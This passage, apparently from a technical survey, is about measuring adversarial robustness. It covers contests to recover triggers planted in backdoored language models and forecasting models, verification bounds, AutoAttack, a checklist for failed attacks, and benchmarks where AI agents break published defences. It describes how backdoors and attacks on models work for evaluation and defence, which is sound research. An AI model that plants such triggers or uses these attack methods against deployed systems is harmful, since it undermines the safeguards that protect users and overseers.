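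The organisers scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's output matched the target and how closely the recovered triggers matched the planted ones. The winning team scored 0.987 for the output but only 0.167 for the triggers, because its search had found other inputs that produced the same outputs. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, so the winner had recovered almost nothing of the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the winner 0.027 above chance, but this takes chance to be 0.14, the bottom of that range.

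The winning team used the gradient to shortlist word swaps and the exact loss to pick one. Maloyan and colleagues list another run of the same method, with public code, that scored only 0.068 for the output. Settings and starting points can therefore matter as much as the method. One team found that a search for one target went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target.

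To find out why the planted triggers were so hard to recover, competitors started searches from the triggers themselves. If a search immediately improves on a planted trigger, the trigger isn't a local maximum of the objective, so even a better search shouldn't be expected to stop there. Searches improved easily on the planted triggers in the practice-round models and, after more steps, on some in the final. If the planted triggers had scored higher than anything the search found, the difficulty would have come from the search.

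Later work on text has met the same difficulty. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that harmless phrases with high probabilities are hard to tell from weak triggers. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) includes among its tasks a contest on code-writing models that also scores the output and the triggers separately.

Recovery worked better in a 2025 contest by the European Space Agency. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, planted triggers in 45 models that forecast spacecraft measurements. When the trigger $\delta$ appears in the input $x$, the forecast $f$ repeats it, so $f(x+\delta)$ is close to $f(x)+\delta$. The obvious objective is to minimise the difference between the two, but an empty trigger makes it exactly zero. The winner instead maximised

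$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x+\delta) - (f(x)+\delta)\|^{1.3} + 0.0001}$$

which is zero for an empty trigger and rewards a strong response that matches the trigger. The search began with 35 simple shapes, tried small changes to the best, and then took gradient steps. Last, it repeatedly replaced the candidate with the model's own response to it, since a true trigger reproduces itself.

The average error, as a fraction of each trigger's range, was 0.044 for the winner, 0.150 for the organisers' gradient method and 0.173 for an empty answer. Only half of the 217 teams did better than the empty answer. The problem was easier than recovering text because the inputs were continuous, competitors knew how long the triggers were and what they did, and people had designed the triggers with simple shapes, as the winner correctly guessed.

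## What a search result proves and how to check it

Planting an adversarial input can reveal that a search is bad, but a search that finds the planted input may still miss the adversarial inputs of the real model. So although one adversarial input proves that the model fails, an unsuccessful search proves nothing about the inputs it didn't reach, which are nearly all of them. If each of 784 pixels can take 17 values, the allowed set contains more than $10^{964}$ images, and a run of 1,000 steps visits 1,000 of them.

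### Bounds from both sides

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that an allowed set contains no adversarial input. Suppose a tester has 1,000 test inputs. The search finds adversarial inputs for 460 of them, and the verifier proves that 480 others are safe. The remaining 60 are undecided, usually because the verifier ran out of time. The adversarial error is therefore between 46 percent, if all 60 are safe, and 52 percent, if none are. Robust accuracy is between 48 and 54 percent.

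A better search can only raise the lower figure, and giving the verifier more computing time can only reduce the upper one. Each program can also be used to check the other. If the search finds an adversarial version of an input that the verifier has proved safe, one of the programs has a bug, or they differ in how they round numbers or feed the image into the network.

The range is for these 1,000 inputs only. If they are a random sample, the range for the error on all inputs of the same kind is wider, roughly 43 to 55 percent, because the usual 95 percent margin for a sample of this size is about 3 points.

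### Exact answers for small networks

Once we know which of a network's ReLU units are on (passing their input along) and which are off (returning zero), the network is a linear function, and its highest margin within an L-infinity budget is easy to find. The full problem is hard because $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off.

An exact solver avoids trying most of these combinations by computing bounds. Take a model with one input $d$ between −1 and 1 and the margin

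$$M(d) = -1 + 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-d) + 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$$

Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the margin is at most −1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.7. This bound is positive, so it doesn't rule out an adversarial input. The solver then splits the problem at $d = 0$. If $d \le 0$, the second unit is off and the margin is at most −0.1. If $d \ge 0$, the first unit is off and the margin is at most −0.2. Both bounds are negative, so no adversarial input exists. If the 0.8 were 1.5, the margin would reach 0.5 at $d = 1$, and the solver would return that point as an adversarial input.

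Another approach passes the whole problem to a standard optimisation program. For a unit with input $a$ between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the output $h$ must satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge a, \quad h \le u s, \quad h \le a - l(1-s), \quad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

These conditions force $h = a$ when $s = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $s = 0$. Everything else in the network is linear. A unit whose input can't change sign within the budget needs no $s$, so small budgets and tight bounds make the problem much easier.

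No known method for deciding whether an adversarial input exists is fast on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. No known algorithm for any NP-complete problem avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A gradient search that always found an adversarial input when one existed, in a number of steps that grew only moderately with the network's size, would give a fast algorithm for every problem in that class. The result concerns only the worst case, so particular networks can still be easy to check.

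An exact solver can measure how far a gradient attack's result is from the smallest successful change. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill started from the output of a gradient attack on a small digit classifier and used the Reluplex solver to look for smaller and smaller successful changes, until it proved that no smaller one existed. Carlini and Wagner's attack came close to the true minimum but didn't always reach it. The solver's results also showed that adversarial training had really made the classifier more robust, increasing the minimum change by a factor of 4.2.

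Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used the second approach in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). For one MNIST classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial input for 4.38 percent of test images and proved all the others safe, so that figure is the exact adversarial error. On every network they considered, their method found more adversarial inputs than a strong gradient attack. These comparisons are encouraging for gradient search, but the networks were small, and several were trained in ways that made them easy to verify. Gradient search may do worse on networks that no solver can verify.

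Newer verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. One such verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the annual international competition for neural network verification every year from 2021 to 2024. Verification still works best on networks trained for it. When Croce and Hein surveyed the field in 2020, though, networks with robustness proofs weren't yet competitive with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

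Randomised smoothing gives proofs for large networks by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the right answer has probability $p > \tfrac12$ under the noise, no change smaller than

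$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in L2 can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the safe radius is 0.32. In practice the tester estimates $p$ from samples, so the proof holds only with high probability.

An L2 radius of 0.32 is much too small to cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget, an L-infinity change of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 1.74, so a proof for the whole budget would need a radius at least that large.

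### When gradient ascent does reach the top

For smooth objectives and small changes, gradient ascent can come with a guarantee. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the change. With a squared L2 penalty, the search maximises

$$P(\delta) = J(x+\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

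Suppose the gradient of $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Over a distance $s$, the slope of $J$ in the direction of travel can rise by at most $Ls$, while the penalty lowers the slope by $\gamma s$. If $\gamma > L$, the slope of $P$ falls along every straight line. $P$ is therefore concave with a single peak, and gradient ascent with suitable steps climbs to it from any starting point.

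The peak $\delta^*$ also has the highest $J$ of any change within an L2 budget equal to its own length. Any change within that budget has a penalty no larger than that of $\delta^*$, so if it had a higher $J$, it would also have a higher $P$. That is impossible because $\delta^*$ maximizes $P$. If $J$ is the logit of a wrong class minus that of the right class, and it is negative at $\delta^*$, then no change within the budget can lift that wrong class above the right one.

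The guarantee covers only small changes to the input. At the peak, the gradient of $J$ equals $\gamma\delta^*$, so the change has length $\|\nabla J\|_2/\gamma$. If $L$ is 40 and the gradient is never longer than 2, the condition $\gamma > 40$ limits the change to less than 0.05. A change of 0.5 would need $\gamma = 4$ or less, and the penalised objective could then have several peaks. The guarantee also requires a smooth network. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off, so no finite $L$ exists. For smooth deep networks, the provable values of $L$ are often very large.

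### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Most published robustness figures for image classifiers rest on searches without any such guarantee, and testers once chose the settings of these searches for themselves. AutoAttack fixes the settings. Croce and Hein combined four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons:

| Attack | Runs per image | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | An untargeted search that adjusts its own step size |
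| APGD on targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target class | An objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target class | A search for the smallest successful change |
| Square | 1 run of 5,000 model queries | A random search that needs no gradient |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On CIFAR-10 the nine targets cover every wrong class, but on ImageNet they cover 9 of 999.

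The targeted version of DLR needed a new denominator:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

With the old denominator, $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, the objective would be exactly −1 whenever the right class had the largest logit and the target class the third largest. Its gradient would then be zero, so the search couldn't move. The new version uses a fourth logit, so it doesn't work with only three classes.

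Croce and Hein chose the DLR loss over the margin loss because DLR failed less badly. Across the models trained for L-infinity robustness, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack, using the same settings for each. In all but two cases, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points. It found these lower accuracies even though some of the original developers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

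RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so the accuracies it lists are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Bartoldson and co-authors (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74 percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record. They also showed people some of the images that had fooled their best classifier, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 percent because some of the changed images no longer fit their original labels. So even at this standard budget, some of the errors aren't clear failures of the model.

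Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. It isn't adapted to detectors that reject inputs or to preprocessing steps without a useful derivative. On such defences, its three gradient attacks may all fail, leaving only Square. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial inputs on ordinary robust classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that combining it with SDM, their staged attack, gave stronger results than either alone. Because AutoAttack is public and fixed, a developer can keep adjusting a defence until the test fails to find adversarial inputs, even if they still exist.

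### Checking a search that failed

The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most work. The order matters because the faults that the early checks can detect would make later results hard to interpret. For example, a thousand restarts on an inconsistent objective provide little evidence about the model.

1. **Objective.** Check on paper that every wrong answer gets a higher value than every right one. If the search uses cross-entropy, look at its final value on the images that survived. On a ten-class model, a value between 0.69 and 2.30 doesn't settle whether another permitted change succeeds. Then divide all logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the attack. The model's answers stay the same, so a large drop in measured accuracy is a bad result, and it points to rounding. Croce and Hein saw this on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and co-authors, where almost every entry of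 the gradient was zero until they rescaled the logits.

2. **Step settings.** Try several step sizes, including one large enough to cross the allowed set in a few steps. It is a bad result if another step size breaks many more images, or if a single FGSM step does better than the full search. Check also that the program keeps every adversarial input it passes through.

3. **More steps.** Run the search for ten times as long. If the measured error is still rising, the first figure was too low. With APGD this requires a fresh run. Its schedule depends on the total number of steps, and a longer run climbs more slowly at first but ends higher, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run aren't a fair 100-step attack.

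4. **More restarts.** Record how many new images each batch of starts breaks. A steady trickle of new successes means that the remaining images need more starts or better ones.

5. **A second objective.** Repeat the attack on the margin or DLR, preferably with a separate run for each wrong class, and compare the results image by image. If the second objective breaks images that the first one missed, the first search was incomplete even if its curve had gone flat.

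6. **A gradient-free search.** Run Square on the survivors. If it breaks more than a handful, the gradients are probably misleading, and the tester should look for masking before trusting any gradient attack on this model.

7. **An adaptive attack.** List every part of the defence and ask what would have to be true of an input that gets past all of them. Then build the simplest attack that aims for such an input. A bad result is a large fall in accuracy once the attack takes account of a part that the earlier searches ignored. If the attack fails, plant an adversarial input and check that the attack can find it.

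At the end, an image counts as broken if any of the searches broke it, even a flawed one.

Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 show how much the fifth check can add. On the ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, APGD's better step rule and ten restarts gained 0.73 points over PGD on the same objective. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has a different objective, was slightly weaker than PGD. But counting an image as broken if either PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded raises the share of broken images 1.57 points above PGD's, to 58.12 percent. Adding the second objective therefore gained about twice as much as improving the search on the first. Running both attacks took twice as many steps as PGD alone, but ten times as many PGD steps would probably have added little.

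No fixed list of attacks is best for every problem. When Sheatsley and colleagues compared their 576 attacks, the ranking depended on the dataset, the norm, and whether the model had been adversarially trained. They advise testers to choose attacks for the problem at hand and to go beyond the few well-known ones.

### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

Papers that propose a new training method often report only the third and fourth checks. They show that accuracy barely falls with more steps or restarts, and conclude that the attack has found nearly everything there is to find. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) do this in *MemLoss*. Their method reuses the adversarial inputs from each epoch of adversarial training in the next epoch. To rule out gradient masking, they attacked a CIFAR-10 network with up to 1,000 steps and, separately, with up to 20 restarts. The first three rows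 of the table come from that check and the last three from their main results.

| Attack at a budget of 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 52.23% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, 1 start | 52.10% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 51.82% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 5 starts | 52.97% |
| PGD on the margin, 40 steps | 50.89% |
| AutoAttack | 49.79% |

Using 25 times as many steps lowered accuracy by 0.13 points, and using 20 times as many starts lowered it by 0.41. Mahdi and colleagues infer from this that the attack is close to its full strength and that the network doesn't mask its gradients. But in the main results, changing the objective lowered accuracy by 2.08 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by 3.18. The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable, since the check with more steps and starts seems to use a network trained for 50 epochs and the main results one trained for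 70. The last three rows can still be compared with each other, and they show that the accuracy measured by a search can level off a few points too high.

A curve can go flat for several reasons. The model may be robust on the remaining images. The runs may end at local maxima of the cross-entropy where the model still classifies the image correctly. The attack may have such a small chance of success per start on each remaining image that 20 starts make no visible difference. Or the gradient may be zero, in which case 1,000 steps leave the image where 40 did. Severe gradient masking therefore produces the flattest curve, so a flat curve isn't evidence against masking. AutoAttack is better evidence because it includes Square, which doesn't use gradients, and its result suggests that most of this network's robustness is real.

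Stopping the search when the curve flattens can also put models in the wrong order. In the same comparison, a network trained with MART had 52.71 percent accuracy under PGD with five starts, and one trained with TRADES had 51.72 percent. AutoAttack reversed the order, lowering the MART network's accuracy to 47.22 percent and the TRADES network's to 48.84 percent.

(Mahdi and colleagues also chose which version of each network to keep by its accuracy under PGD on the test set. This tends to make all of the reported accuracies a little too high.)

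### Watching the run itself

A tester can also record what happens during a run. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, an August 2026 study by Durgule, does this for three versions of one small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows their accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts.

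| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule recorded one run on each of 3,000 images that the network classified correctly without an attack. The average loss rose similarly on the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first wrong answer. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, the one trained at 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the one trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly throughout the run. Durgule concludes that loss curves describe the optimisation but do not measure robustness, and that steps to failure are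 more informative.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly because the recorded runs in the study used a budget of 0.1. At that budget, the two robust networks' accuracies under attack differ by only 2.3 points, so similar loss curves are to be expected. The 60-point gap occurs at a budget of 0.2, for which the study shows no loss curves. The number of steps to failure can't have differed greatly either. The accuracies imply that about 85 and 89 percent of the initially correct images survive the attack, so only 15 and 11 percent have failure times. The step count also includes the survivors, so it partly repeats the robust accuracy it is supposed to explain.

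Loss curves are a poor measure of robustness because an average loss doesn't count errors. Steps to failure are useful for checking whether the run was long enough. If many first errors occur in the last few steps, it was too short.

The study also measured how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, so the more robust network had the less steady gradient. Gradients that change direction are a reason to look for masking, but this evidence, from one small network and one dataset, suggests that they don't prove it.

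### Automating adaptive attacks

The first six checks are easy to automate, and AutoAttack already covers much of them, but the seventh is harder. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the thirteen defences they studied that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. They sorted their lessons into six themes, such as attacking the whole defence, concentrating on its important parts, and making the objective consistent, but no theme applied to more than seven of the defences. The tools were all well known, and the work was in reading the paper and code, guessing why the defence might fail, trying an attack, and revising the guess.

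*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models can break published image defences without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87 percent of the defences in a set of teaching exercises but only 37 percent of those in real research code. The best single model reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 79 percent and 30 percent, respectively. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, was nearly as good on the exercises at 75 percent but broke only 13 percent of the defences in real code.

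In an earlier version of the work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 24 exercises and 51 implementations from research papers. The agent gets the defence's code, a working version of the model, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend this to PGD.

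The stages show where the agents got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that version, the agent got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. A single FGSM step worked on 13 and the full attack on 11. Some failures had little to do with adversarial inputs. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Other failures were closer to the difficulty Tramèr and colleagues describe. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which gives a useless gradient. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take PGD steps but never worked out how to correct their direction.

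The success criterion makes these percentages hard to interpret as a measure of skill. An attack succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to half its clean accuracy or less, even if a better attack would reduce it to zero. Some defences may keep more than half of their clean accuracy under any attack, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100 percent. Published attacks on some of the defences may also have been in a model's training data, although giving the agent the attack paper didn't help it much.

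The claim "cannot be automated" is too strong given the 2025 evidence, because agents broke more than a third of the real defences without human help. The agents were still far from replacing an expert, but the models tested are now more than a year old, and much of what stopped them was ordinary programming. *Claudini* (2026) also reports that a pipeline of AI agents discovered gradient-based attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, though these are general algorithms rather than attacks designed around one defence.

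Automation is safer for finding failures than for ruling them out. If an agent returns an adversarial input, a short program can check the size of the change and run the original model on the input, however the agent found it. If the agent returns nothing, its search may have failed for any of the reasons in the checklist, and someone still has to read the search record to find out which.
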